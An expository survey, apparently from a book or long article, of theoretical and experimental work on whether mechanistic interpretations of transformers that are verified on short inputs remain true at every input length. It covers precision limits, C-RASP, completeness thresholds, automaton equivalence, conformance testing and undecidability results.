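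Theorists often assume that precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, because this keeps equal weights from rounding to zero. A proof that assumes this, or exact real numbers, describes an idealised network. Rounding may still make the deployed network depart from the interpretation.

Qiao and colleagues use rounding to prove a more general limit. In fixed precision, rotary positions eventually repeat and very small exponentials round to zero. They conclude that a fixed-precision transformer can't compute any function whose answer keeps changing as one part of the input is repeated more times. One such function is the sum of a string of 1s, which changes with each extra 1. The limit applies even if the transformer writes out intermediate steps.

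Rounding can occasionally prevent dilution. Software normally subtracts the highest score before taking exponentials, so a token whose score is 10 below the highest gets weight $e^{-10}$, or 0.000045. With four decimal places, this rounds to zero, so adding more such tokens doesn't dilute the head's attention to the largest number.

### A shortcut that agrees on short inputs

The network may also be running a different algorithm from the interpretation's, one that gives the same answers on short inputs. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. Some actions add a ball of a given colour to a bag, and others remove every ball of that colour. The last action that added or removed red balls determines whether the bag contains one. A shortcut is to subtract the number of red removals from the number of red additions and check whether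 the result is positive.

If the bag starts with no red ball and a removal is forbidden when there is nothing to remove, the only possible sequences of one or two actions are "add", "add, add" and "add, remove". Both methods give the right answer on each. On "add, add, remove", the shortcut gives 2 − 1 = 1, which wrongly indicates that the empty bag contains a red ball. If an addition is also forbidden when the bag already has a red ball, additions and removals alternate and the shortcut is right at every length.

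Suppose a network uses the shortcut. The interpretation "finds the last change" passes every check up to length two and fails at length three. The interpretation "counts additions minus removals" is still true at length three, even though the network gets the task wrong there. A network that counts correctly only up to some threshold could produce a similar coincidence up to much greater lengths.

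Singh and colleagues found a less tidy shortcut when they removed softmax from their copying head. The head's preference for each distance was then a sum of waves with 64 adjustable numbers. Training fixed the values of this sum at no more than 16 distances, and many different curves pass through the same 16 points. The curve that training selected gave an accuracy of 0.96 at the training lengths and 0.07 at length 48, compared with 1.00 for the version with softmax. This curve is hardly an algorithm for copying, but on short inputs it gave almost the same answers as one.

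### Experiments on longer inputs

Researchers often test whether a network stays accurate on longer inputs, but seem to test much less often whether an interpretation of it stays true. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early study of the second question. Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to ten levels deep. They then simplified the vectors used to compute the second layer's attention, as researchers do to visualise them, and ran the simplified network in place of the original.

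Keeping only four of the 32 dimensions preserved nearly 100% of the network's predictions on familiar bracket patterns, which were at most 30 tokens long. On unfamiliar patterns, the original network was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often made different predictions. A researcher who relied on the simplified version would therefore have underestimated the original network.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, by doing slightly better than the original network when brackets nested more deeply than in training. The original was only about 75% accurate there. The simplified version gave all the attention to the token with the highest score, which matches the readable account that the head finds the most recent unmatched bracket. It worked well at the nesting depths seen in training. Friedman and colleagues attribute part of the difference on deeper nesting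 to the original network giving some attention to other tokens even when the right token has the highest score. This spread of attention resembles dilution, and the simplification removed it.

Length only partly caused these results. Errors of the first kind also occurred on unfamiliar sequences of 32 tokens or fewer, so the new structure mattered too. In networks trained on Java code, the researchers found no extra disagreement on more deeply nested Java, but they did find it in other programming languages, most of all where the network had to repeat an earlier word. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

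Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, isolate the effect of length more cleanly. They trained 12-layer rotary transformers, with one head per layer, on two tasks that involve up to four jumps through a sequence. In the number task, each number specifies how many places to jump back. In the letter task, the second letter of a pair identifies the next pair to visit. They inspected the heads' attention and interpreted it as carrying out "go back this many places" in the first task and "find the matching letter" in the second.

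They then lengthened the inputs with extra tokens that the network could ignore. On the letter task, accuracy stayed above 90% up to length 850, about 53 times the original length. On the number task, the network barely generalized beyond its training lengths.

They had predicted this difference from a one-layer construction of each operation. In the number construction, the gap between the two highest scores is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$, which falls from 0.077 at length 16 to 0.002 at length 100. The corresponding limit for letters, calculated from an angle measured in the trained network, falls only from 0.26 to 0.13. That limit reaches zero near length 291, but the trained network was still over 90% accurate at length 850. The construction predicts the order of the two tasks correctly, but it can't fully describe how the letter network works.

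The researchers also found this pattern in GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which they tested with reasoning switched off, on versions of the task that need a single jump. At length 100, every model scored below 0.1 with numbers and above 0.65 with letters. The tests measured only the models' answers, so the results fit the account of positional and symbolic heads but don't show which heads these models used.

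Some interpretations remain true on longer inputs. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studies looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, on a task that follows a chain of relations between entities. It interprets one such network as storing the current entity at a fixed position and moving to the next relation on each pass. The network was trained on lengths up to 12, but the attention pattern continued at greater lengths, and at length 15 the researchers could still recover the stored entity with 100% accuracy. This is direct evidence about the mechanism, although it extends only three tokens beyond the training lengths.

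The evidence is weaker for circuits in pretrained language models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-2 circuits for completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. A circuit found on plain prompts had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those prompts and −0.41 on prompts with added filler. The circuit was already a poor interpretation on the plain prompts, so the drop doesn't show that an interpretation true of short inputs fails on longer ones.

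### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

Huang, Yang and colleagues give a theory of when a transformer trained on short inputs should succeed on long ones. They express tasks in C-RASP, a small language of counting and comparison rules. A program for "more a's than b's" counts each symbol up to the current position i and compares the counts:

$$C_a(i) = \#\{j \le i : x_j = a\}, \qquad C_b(i) = \#\{j \le i : x_j = b\}, \qquad \text{accept if } C_a(i) > C_b(i)$$

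The relevant version can also use fixed, repeating patterns of positions, such as odd and even, and positional relations between nearby tokens, such as "immediately before".

| Task | C-RASP program? |
|---|---|
| More a's than b's | yes |
| Correct nesting of one type of bracket | yes |
| A string of a's has even length | yes, using repeating positions |
| Copying a string with no repeated symbols | yes, using nearby positions |
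| Copying any string | no |
| Adding two numbers of any length | no |
| Odd or even number of a's among other symbols | no |
| The last symbol other than e is b | no |

Their theorem concerns an idealised form of training. For each n, a learner considers the transformers with a window of n tokens that match the target function on every input up to length n/2, and picks one that is close to the simplest. A simple transformer has few layers and heads, low precision, small weights and little position-based attention between distant tokens. If the target function has a C-RASP program of the kind described, there is a length $N_0$ such that, for every n above $N_0$, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n, including those longer than n/2, which were not used to choose it.

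The proof works because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms. Each one either disagrees with the target at some finite length or agrees with it at every length. Once the training inputs are long enough, they rule out every algorithm that disagrees.

Tasks without a program often lack one because too much information must pass from the first half of the input to the second. In the transformers covered by the theorem, everything the second half needs from the first fits into $C\log N$ bits, where N is the length of each half and C depends on the transformer. Copying a string of 1,000 arbitrary binary symbols requires 1,000 bits, but the limit at that length is about 10C bits and grows much more slowly than the string.

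The researchers trained transformers on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. They chose the training settings partly by performance on lengths up to 100, so only the longest group was independent of that choice. The theory correctly predicted success and failure on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of sequences that a machine with fixed memory can recognise. Thirteen of the 17 languages have a C-RASP program, and the transformers extended to longer inputs on those 13 but not on the other four. These results strongly support the theory at up to three times the training length, but the experiments don't cover longer inputs.

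Sarrof and colleagues later applied the framework to checking plans. If the set of objects is fixed and every action changes whatever it is supposed to change, counting is enough to check a plan, so the task has a C-RASP program. Without the condition on actions, some planning problems amount to finding the last relevant action, which is the task in the final row of the table.

The framework helps judge an interpretation that has passed only a bounded check. If the interpretation is "decides whether the number of a's is odd", a perfect result up to length 50 is weak evidence about length 150, because training rarely produces a network that still computes this on longer inputs. For "more a's than b's", the same result is stronger evidence. Neither judgement is proven for a particular trained network, because ordinary training doesn't follow the idealised procedure and the theorem doesn't cover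 rotary encoding. Even where the theorem applies, $N_0$ is only known to exist. Huang, Yang and colleagues leave a practical upper bound on it as an open problem, so a researcher can't use the theorem to determine whether a check up to length 50 went far enough.

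## When a check up to some length settles every length

For some classes of programs, researchers can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the programs. A bounded check up to that length then proves the unbounded claim. Huang, Yang and colleagues' theorem doesn't provide such a calculation.

### A threshold for one pair, a bound for a class

Take a network M and an interpretation P that both have an output at every length. A completeness threshold for this pair is a length N such that

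$$\big(\forall x \in \Sigma^{\le N}:\ d(M,x) = P(x)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\forall x \in \Sigma^{*}:\ d(M,x) = P(x)\big)$$

Every pair of programs M and P has a threshold N such that if they agree on all inputs up to length N, they agree on inputs of every length. Any N works if M and P agree everywhere, and otherwise the length of their shortest counterexample works. This doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know whether M and P agree, so a useful threshold has to come from other information, such as the size of the two programs.

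Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, define a quantity of this kind for a whole class. Let $\mathcal{F}_c$ be the set of functions computed by the programs in a class whose size is at most c, where size might mean the number of bits in the code. The length complexity of $\mathcal{F}_c$ is

$$N(\mathcal{F}_c) = \min\{\,n : \text{any two different } f, f' \in \mathcal{F}_c \text{ disagree on some input of length} \le n\,\}$$

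Only finitely many programs have size c or less. Each pair that differs on some input has a shortest counterexample, and $N(\mathcal{F}_c)$ is the length of the longest of these. This length is a completeness threshold for every pair in the class of size c or less. To use it, a researcher must know that the network and the interpretation both belong to the class, and an upper limit on their sizes. From here on, inputs include the empty input, which has length zero.

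### Finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and it accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. If two automata with m and n states accept different sets of strings, they disagree on some string of length at most m + n − 2.

To prove this, we sort all m + n states into two groups, accepting and rejecting. (If one group is empty, the automata give the same answer on every string.) In each round, we separate two states in the same group if some symbol leads them to different groups. After k rounds, two states share a group exactly when no string of length k or less leads one to acceptance and the other to rejection. Each round either adds a group or changes nothing, and once a round changes nothing, no later round can. The sorting starts with two groups and can't end with more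 than m + n, so it finishes within m + n − 2 rounds. If the two start states are still in the same group, the automata agree on every string.

The bound can't be lower. Suppose automaton A has one state and accepts everything, while automaton B has p states in a cycle, moves one step at every symbol, and rejects only in the last state. B then rejects strings of length p − 1, 2p − 1 and so on. The bound is 1 + p − 2 = p − 1, which is the length at which A and B first disagree. With p = 1,000, the interpretation "accepts everything" is right about B at every length up to 998 and wrong at 999. Agreement up to length 998 therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on longer strings, whereas agreement up to 999 would guarantee it at every length.

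There are about $2^{1{,}000}$ binary strings of length up to 999, but a computer doesn't have to try them all. It can run both automata together and list the pairs of states they reach. There are at most $mn$ such pairs, which is 1,000 in this case. A large threshold is therefore not a problem when a program has few enough states to list.

### A computable bound is the same thing as an equivalence test

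Chen and colleagues prove that a class has a computable upper bound on its length complexity exactly when equivalence in the class is decidable. "Decidable" means that an algorithm can correctly determine, for any two programs in the class, whether they compute the same function. The proof assumes that every program halts on every input, that there are finitely many programs up to each size, and that a computer can list the programs in order of size.

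Suppose first that there is a computable bound B(c) that is never smaller than $N(\mathcal{F}_c)$. To compare two programs, we can let c be the larger of their sizes, compute B(c), and run both programs on every input up to that length. The programs are equivalent exactly when they agree on all these inputs, because any two inequivalent programs of size at most c disagree on at least one of them.

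Suppose instead that there is an algorithm for deciding equivalence. Given c, list all the programs of size at most c and apply the algorithm to each pair. For each inequivalent pair, try inputs in order of length until the two programs disagree. This search ends because a disagreement exists. The longest counterexample found this way has length $N(\mathcal{F}_c)$.

The second argument needs the equivalence algorithm to decide which pairs to search. Without it, the computer would search forever for a disagreement between two equivalent programs. This limits the theorem's practical use, because someone who has an equivalence algorithm can apply it directly to M and P. The theorem does identify the classes for which looking for a length bound is futile, such as context-free grammars, which define the syntax of most programming languages.

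### Fixed-precision transformers

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that fixed-precision transformers, which round every number to a constant number of bits even inside attention, do have a computable bound. For p bits of precision, vectors of width d and L layers, the length complexity is at most

$$2^{\mathrm{poly}(p,\,d,\,L)}$$

where poly stands for some polynomial. The proof translates the transformer into logic.

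The translation starts from the fact that rounding limits how far a transformer can count. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, show that in fixed precision only a bounded number of attention weights can be non-zero, however long the input. Such a transformer can count only up to a threshold. It can test for "at least three a's" or for 2·(number of a's) + (number of b's) ≥ 4, but not for "more a's than b's" at every length, because that requires subtracting one unlimited count from another.

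Threshold counts translate into a temporal logic with one operator, ◇, meaning "at some earlier position". Evaluated just after the last token, ◇a is true if the input contains an a, and "at least three a's" becomes

$$\Diamond(a \wedge \Diamond(a \wedge \Diamond a))$$

A weighted sum becomes a list of alternatives. For example, the sum above reaches 4 if the input has two a's, or one a and two b's, or four b's. These formulas can be very long, because a threshold of k takes k nested operators and a p-bit number can be nearly as large as $2^p$.

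If any string satisfies a formula of this logic with q ◇ operators, then some string of at most q tokens does too. To shorten a satisfying string, we keep the first position at which ψ is true for each operator ◇ψ, and delete the rest. This leaves at most q tokens, one for each operator. The truth value of "ψ was true earlier" changes at most once along the original string, from false to true, and we keep the position that changes it. Every part of the formula therefore keeps its truth value at the remaining positions and at the end, so the shortened string still satisfies the formula.

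Finally, let $\varphi_M$ and $\varphi_P$ be the formulas for the inputs that the network and the interpretation accept. The formula

$$(\varphi_M \wedge \neg\varphi_P) \vee (\neg\varphi_M \wedge \varphi_P)$$

is true of exactly the counterexamples. If there are any, at least one is no longer than the number of different ◇ operators in the two formulas, and that number is a completeness threshold.

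Writing "largest number" in this logic takes 64 operators. The answer is 63 if ◇63 is true, 62 if ◇62 is true and ◇63 is false, and so on. If a network's outputs could be written with 1,000 operators, a check up to length 1,064 would cover every length. The trained models of Gross and colleagues have learned position vectors, so this calculation doesn't apply to them.

### Why rounding doesn't remove "earlier"

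Li and Cotterell use a second layer to let a transformer always tell whether an a has occurred, even if its attention weights vanish when there are many a's. The table shows their construction for the input a, b, a, b, a, in the extreme case where a head's weights vanish as soon as it attends to more than one token.

| | a | b | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to "was there an earlier a?" | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
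| First layer's answer | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Token is an a and the first layer's answer is yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Second layer: was there an earlier token of that kind? | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Yes in either layer | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first layer fails from the fourth token onwards, because there are then two earlier a's. The second layer attends only to a's at which the first layer still worked. There are never more than a few of those, so the second layer's weights don't vanish.

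With this construction, a fixed-precision transformer can evaluate every formula in the logic, and Li and Cotterell prove that it can do nothing more. They also trained transformers on a range of formal languages. The transformers generalized to longer inputs with 100% accuracy on the languages the logic can define and always made errors on the rest. Their theoretical model has no position encoding, and each token attends only to earlier tokens, not to itself.

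### At least 2^p copies of a

Yang and colleagues show by example that the bound must be exponential. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly the strings that contain at least $2^p$ copies of a. With p = 8, the threshold is 256 copies, so the interpretation "always reject" is right on every input shorter than 256 tokens. If the vocabulary is {a, b}, there are $2^{256} - 1$ such inputs. At length 256, the interpretation is wrong only on the string of 256 a's.

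The first counterexample has 65,536 tokens with 16 bits and about 4.3 billion with 32 bits, so no proof can reduce the bound for the whole class below $2^p$. A particular network in the class may have a much lower threshold, but proving that requires analyzing its weights.

### An explicit length

The polynomial in Yang and colleagues' bound is unspecified, so nobody can calculate a stopping length from it. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, come much closer with a formula. They rely on another of Li and Cotterell's results, that this logic matches the partially ordered automata, which never return to a state after leaving it. (The 1,000-state cycle does return to its first state, so these transformers can't compute it.)

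Henry and colleagues treat the interpretation as a second transformer. They combine the two transformers into one automaton, which moves permanently into a "disagreement" state as soon as the outputs differ. The shortest route to that state wastes no symbols on staying in the same place. It is therefore no longer than the automaton's height, the longest chain of moves from one state to a different one. They prove two upper bounds on the height, and the smaller one is a completeness threshold. The first is

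$$C_1 = \binom{rL + |\Sigma|}{|\Sigma|}$$

where L is the number of layers in the larger transformer and r is a constant that depends on the number format. The second doesn't depend on the vocabulary but grows exponentially with the width of a head.

Even if r were only 1, a four-layer network with six symbols would have $C_1 = 210$, and about $2.6 \times 10^{163}$ inputs have that length. With GPT-2's 12 layers and 50,257-token vocabulary, $C_1$ would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ tokens. For heads of GPT-2's width and 16-bit numbers, the second bound would be over $10^{300}$.

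GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so both thresholds are far longer than any input it can receive. GPT-2 also has layer normalisation, which Henry and colleagues leave out, and learned position vectors. Two networks with learned positions can be identical except for the vector at the last position in the window, so a bound that depends only on size cannot be shorter than the window.

### Heads that find the latest match

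Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study unique-hard attention, in which a head reads only the position with the highest score. Ties go to the leftmost or the rightmost position, depending on the design. They prove that equivalence for these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete. An algorithm can therefore decide it, but in the worst case this requires memory exponential in the transformers' size $n$ and, under standard assumptions, doubly exponential time, roughly $2^{2^n}$.

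The difficulty comes from transformers that check a very long count. In a simplified version, the input is a list of rows with $2^n$ cells each. Each cell contains one bit and an n-bit address giving its column, so the bits in a row form a binary number. For each cell, an attention head finds the most recent earlier cell with the same address, the one directly above it. The transformer uses this to check that every row is the previous row plus one, and it accepts only if the rows count from all zeros to all ones.

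| n | Cells in a row | Rows in the shortest accepted input | Cells in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 137,438,953,472 |

The transformer's size grows only polynomially with n, because it handles n-bit addresses and never has to store a row. "Always reject" correctly describes its behavior on every input shorter than those in the table. The real construction follows a Turing machine step by step, so its inputs are even longer than the table's.

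This result differs from the single exponential for fixed-precision softmax because the heads can find the latest match. Once "an a occurred earlier" is true, it stays true, but "the latest cell in this column contains a 1" can change in every row, so the argument for short witnesses fails. If every head looks only at earlier positions and takes the leftmost match, the transformers are again equivalent to the logic with one operator. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input has a better upper bound of nondeterministic exponential time, which means that an algorithm could confirm a correct guess in exponential time.

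Trained heads with position encodings can learn to attend to the most recent token of some kind, as Friedman and colleagues' bracket-matching heads did. This weakens the case for applying Yang and colleagues' bound to language models.

### Smaller classes

The bounds are lower for simpler programs. Chen and colleagues consider C-RASP programs that read a string of 0s and 1s of length n and accept it when

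$$a \cdot (\text{number of 1s}) - b \cdot n > d$$

where a, b and d are whole numbers no larger than T in absolute value. Any two different programs of this form disagree by a length of order $T^2$. If T is 100, that is 10,000 tokens multiplied by an unspecified constant.

Their second class has two layers. At every position, each of the K heads in the first layer tests whether the fraction of 1s so far exceeds a fixed value. The second layer takes a weighted sum of how often each head's test succeeds. The bound is $T^{O(K)}$, so the number of heads is in the exponent.

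The proof represents each string as a path on a graph, with the length so far on one axis and the number of 1s so far on the other. Each head corresponds to a straight line through the origin, and the program's answer depends only on what fraction of the path lies above each line. If two programs differ, they give different answers on some region of these fractions. The coefficients are whole numbers no larger than T, so this region can't be extremely thin. A path whose fractions lie in the middle of the region leaves some room for error, and a reasonably short string can follow that path closely enough to make the programs give different answers.

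These programs are very limited. Yang and colleagues prove that the two-layer class can't check brackets nested up to a fixed depth, because it has no constants for conditions such as "at most four brackets are open". Ordinary two-layer C-RASP allows such constants, and it has no computable bound.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, work with the idealised transformers of Huang, Yang and colleagues, whose attention scores are multiplied by the logarithm of the input length. For one layer, they prove that if two transformers' outputs differ by at most ε on every input up to a certain length, they differ by at most a constant multiple of ε on all inputs. Apart from a constant factor, that length is

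$$\max\left\{\,2^{p/\gamma},\ \frac{W^2\,\Delta^7\,|\Sigma|^6\,\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

Here γ is the smallest non-zero gap between two possible attention scores, W measures the size of the weights, Δ is the number of positions after which the position vectors repeat, and τ is how far back the head's positional bias extends.

Beyond length $2^{p/\gamma}$, every weight except the highest rounds to zero, and the head takes a plain average over the top-scoring tokens. Its output depends on the proportions of different tokens among them. A shorter input can reproduce those proportions almost exactly, so the transformers can't behave very differently on the long input.

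With 16 bits and a gap of 0.5, the first term is $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the factor $|\Sigma|^6$ alone is about $1.6 \times 10^{28}$. Izzo and colleagues say that the plain averaging can begin at much shorter lengths, and they observed it in a small trained model. In their experiments, the error levelled off as test inputs grew, and at a lower value after training on longer inputs. These results support the general form of the theorem but don't test its particular powers.

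Even where the bound applies, approximate agreement doesn't determine the projected decision. Izzo and colleagues' two-layer result has the same limitation, and its bound grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

### A few long strings

Exhaustive checks start with the shortest inputs, which may be the least informative. For the network that needs 256 a's to accept, checking every input up to length 255 can't refute "always reject", but a single random string of 1,000 a's and b's almost certainly can, since it will contain about 500 a's.

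Henry and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. In their partially ordered automaton, a random symbol has at least a 1 in |Σ| chance of moving the automaton out of any state it can leave. After enough symbols, the automaton has almost certainly reached a state it can never leave, so checking longer strings adds little information. For two symbols and a height of at most 20, if the network and the interpretation disagree on at most 1% of all strings up to length 78, they disagree on less than 3% of the strings up to any greater length.

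The theorem also covers a learner that sees only a sample of strings. Its bound on the error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_s \cdot \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/|\Sigma|) \ge C]}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of samples, K is the maximum length, C is the bound on the height, and the probability is that of at least C successes in K trials. With two symbols and C = 20, the probability is about one in a million at K = 20 and 56% at K = 40. Doubling the length thus lowers the bound as much as taking 590,000 times as many samples.

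Testing on random strings still misses rare exceptions. If a network accepts only inputs that begin with 20 a's, "always reject" is wrong on about one random string in a million, however long the strings are. An exhaustive check would find the counterexample at length 20. The theorem limits how often the interpretation is wrong, so it can't replace a completeness threshold for a claim of exact agreement.

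### Assuming a cap on hidden states

The bounds so far require some knowledge of how the network was built. Conformance testing instead treats the network as a black box. The tester supplies inputs, observes outputs and can restart the box. A finite set of such tests can prove equivalence at every length if the tester assumes a cap on the number of states. Without such an assumption, the tests can't prove anything about all lengths, because the box might contain a cycle longer than any test.

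The classic procedure is Chow's method, from 1978. The interpretation is an automaton with n states, none of them redundant, and the tester assumes that the box behaves like an automaton with at most m states. For each state of the interpretation, the tester chooses a string that leads to it, then extends that string with every string of up to m − n + 1 symbols. The tester extends each result again with every string from a set chosen to tell the interpretation's states apart. If the box gives the expected answer every time, it matches the interpretation on strings of every length.

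The final strings show that the box has at least n states that behave differently from one another, so at most m − n others can be hidden. Any hidden state that the box can reach is within m − n symbols of a state already visited, and one more symbol tests each move out of it.

This takes far fewer tests than trying every string up to length m + n − 2. With two symbols, n = 50 and m = 52, it takes at most 50 × 15 × 49 = 36,750 tests, while there are about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ strings up to length 100. But each extra state in the cap roughly doubles the number of tests with two symbols, and would multiply it by about 50,000 with GPT-2's vocabulary.

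The proof holds only if the assumed cap on the number of states is correct. Suppose the interpretation is "accepts everything" and the tester assumes at most 10 states. The tests are then all the strings up to length 10, and the 1,000-state cycle passes every one, even though it rejects some longer strings.

A recurrent network carries a fixed-size vector from one token to the next, so an upper bound on its number of states can be calculated from the number format rather than guessed. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that D numbers of k bits each allow at most $2^{kD}$ states. Ten 8-bit numbers already allow $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$, which is far too many for Chow's method.

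A transformer can attend to every earlier token, so an automaton equivalent to even a small transformer may need an enormous number of states. In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao trained two-layer transformers to read an n-bit binary number and write the next one. The transformer size needed for this task grows only polynomially with n. An automaton needs at least $2^n$ states, because each of the $2^n$ numbers has a different correct continuation, so its state must record every bit after reading the number. A tester who assumes a cap of 1,000 states has therefore assumed that the network can't do this task for ten-bit numbers, which would take at least 1,024 states.

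## When no such length can be computed, and proofs by induction that still succeed

For some classes of programs, size alone is enough to compute a completeness threshold, a length up to which agreement between two programs guarantees agreement at every length. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for programs in C-RASP, the language of counting and comparison rules, even those that correspond to two-layer transformers. Researchers can still prove many particular pairs equivalent at every length, usually by induction over input positions.

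### The balanced-brackets program

A C-RASP program is a list of rules, each with a value at every position of the input. A Boolean rule is true or false. It can test which symbol stands at the position, combine other Boolean rules with "and", "or" and "not", or compare two counts. A counting rule gives a whole number. It can count the positions, up to and including the current one, at which a Boolean rule is true. It can also add and subtract such counts and constants, but it can't multiply one count by another. The program accepts an input if its last rule is true at the last position.

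Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, use balanced brackets as their example. Let L be the number of opening brackets so far and R the number of closing brackets. The other two rules are

$$V = (L < R), \qquad D = (\#V = 0) \wedge (L = R)$$

V is true wherever the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones, and #V is the number of such positions so far. D, the last rule, is true if V has never been true and the numbers of opening and closing brackets are now equal. The table shows the program running on the input `[ ] ] [`.

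| | `[` | `]` | `]` | `[` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| V | false | false | true | false |
| #V | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | false | true | false | false |

The final counts are equal, but the program rejects the input because of the violation at the third position. The program's depth is two because D counts the positions where V is true, and V compares counts. Depth matches the number of layers in the corresponding transformer.

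### How a string encodes a multiplication

The theorem concerns emptiness, the question of whether a program accepts any string. An algorithm that decides equivalence could also decide emptiness, by checking whether a program is equivalent to one that always rejects. Proving that no algorithm decides emptiness therefore also proves that none decides equivalence.

The proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to tell whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this for every equation. Yang and colleagues show how to turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution. An algorithm for emptiness would therefore solve Hilbert's problem, so no such algorithm exists.

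Any polynomial equation breaks down into steps of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x·y = z. For example, xy = x + y becomes x·y = z and x + y = z. A string encodes a variable's value as the number of times that variable's symbol occurs. C-RASP can check the first two forms directly by comparing sums of counts, but multiplication is harder because C-RASP can't multiply counts.

The solution is to make the string itself carry out the multiplication as repeated addition. Besides x, y and z, the alphabet has two extra symbols, Y and Z, and the string has the form

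$$x^n\,(z^n\, y\, Z^n\, Y)^m$$

where $x^n$ means n copies of x. The string has n x's and m y's, and each of the m blocks contributes n z's, so the number of z's is n·m. For 2 × 3 = 6, the string is `xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY`, where the spaces only make the blocks visible.

The program now has to reject every string without this form. The following conditions are enough, and each compares only sums and differences of counts.

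| Where it applies | Condition | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| every position | #y = #Y or #y = #Y + 1 | y and Y alternate, starting with y |
| every x | #y = 0 and #z = 0 | the x's come first |
| every z | #y = #Y | z's stand before the y of their block |
| every Z | #y = #Y + 1 | Z's stand between y and Y |
| every y | #z − #Z = #x | the block has n z's |
| every Y | #z = #Z | the block has n Z's |
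| last position | #y = #Y and #z = #Z | the last block is complete |

The program needs the extra symbols because a C-RASP count can never go back to zero. After three blocks there are 3n z's, which the program would have to compare with three times the number of x's. Doing this for any number of blocks would itself require multiplication. The Z's cancel the z's of the same block, so #z − #Z returns to zero at each Y and the program can compare the next block with the x's.

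To combine several steps, the program reads one string for each, separated by a marker. It restricts each count to one part by also counting the markers so far, and it requires each variable to occur the same number of times in every part whose equation uses it. For xy = x + y with x = y = 2, the string `xxzzyZZYzzyZZY` followed by the marker and `xxyyzzzz` passes. A condition that must hold at every y is met when the number of y's that break it is zero, so two levels of counting are enough for the whole program.

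Small equations can have enormous solutions. The smallest solution of $a^2 = 61b^2 + 1$ with b at least 1 is a = 1,766,319,049 and b = 226,153,980. The C-RASP program for this equation would fit on a few pages, but the part of the string that squares a has more than 6 × 10¹⁸ symbols. "Always reject" is therefore wrong for this program, even though it is correct on every input that anyone could check. In general, no computable function of an equation's size limits how large its smallest solution can be, so none limits the length of the first counterexample either.

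### Which transformers the theorem covers

Yang and colleagues' theorem applies to transformers that round numbers to a constant number of bits everywhere except inside attention, where they sum over all positions exactly and round only the result. They round down, so an average of −1/n becomes a small negative number rather than zero. This lets them distinguish "one more b than a's" from "equally many" at every length. A fixed-precision transformer, which also rounds inside attention, can count only up to a threshold. Whether a computable bound exists therefore depends on where the rounding happens.

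The theorem also covers any larger class of transformers that can run every C-RASP program. The theorem doesn't contradict Izzo, Nichani and Lee's bound for two-layer transformers. In their model, the output of the calculation at each position can change only gradually as its input changes, while every known translation of C-RASP into a transformer needs a step whose output can jump, such as rounding. Yang and colleagues suggest that testing whether two counts are exactly equal requires such a step.

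Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, prove emptiness undecidable for another simple model. It has two softmax attention layers and no position encoding, and every token can attend to every other, so the order of the tokens makes no difference. These transformers can multiply counts directly. Suppose each head spreads its attention equally over n tokens. The first layer computes the fraction of x's, #x/n, at every position. Each position keeps this number if its token is a y and replaces it with zero otherwise. The second layer then averages the results:

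$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\#y \cdot \frac{\#x}{n}\right) = \frac{\#x \cdot \#y}{n^2}$$

For this model, two x's, three y's and six z's in any order encode 2 × 3 = 6, which takes 11 symbols instead of the 20 that C-RASP needs. Sälzer and colleagues also prove that if order doesn't matter, C-RASP can express only properties built from linear comparisons of counts, so the encoding by Yang and colleagues has to use the order of the symbols. In experiments, transformers easily learned tasks such as "the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's". A trained network may therefore compute a function that has no C-RASP program.

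*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* contains an earlier proof that relies on more powerful parts. The transformers it uses attend only to the highest-scoring positions, and their position encoding includes the position number and the sum of all position numbers up to it. Such a transformer can read a string as a triangle of tiles, written row by row, and check that each tile fits its neighbours. No algorithm can tell, for every set of tiles, whether such a triangle exists with a given first and last tile. The result still holds if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

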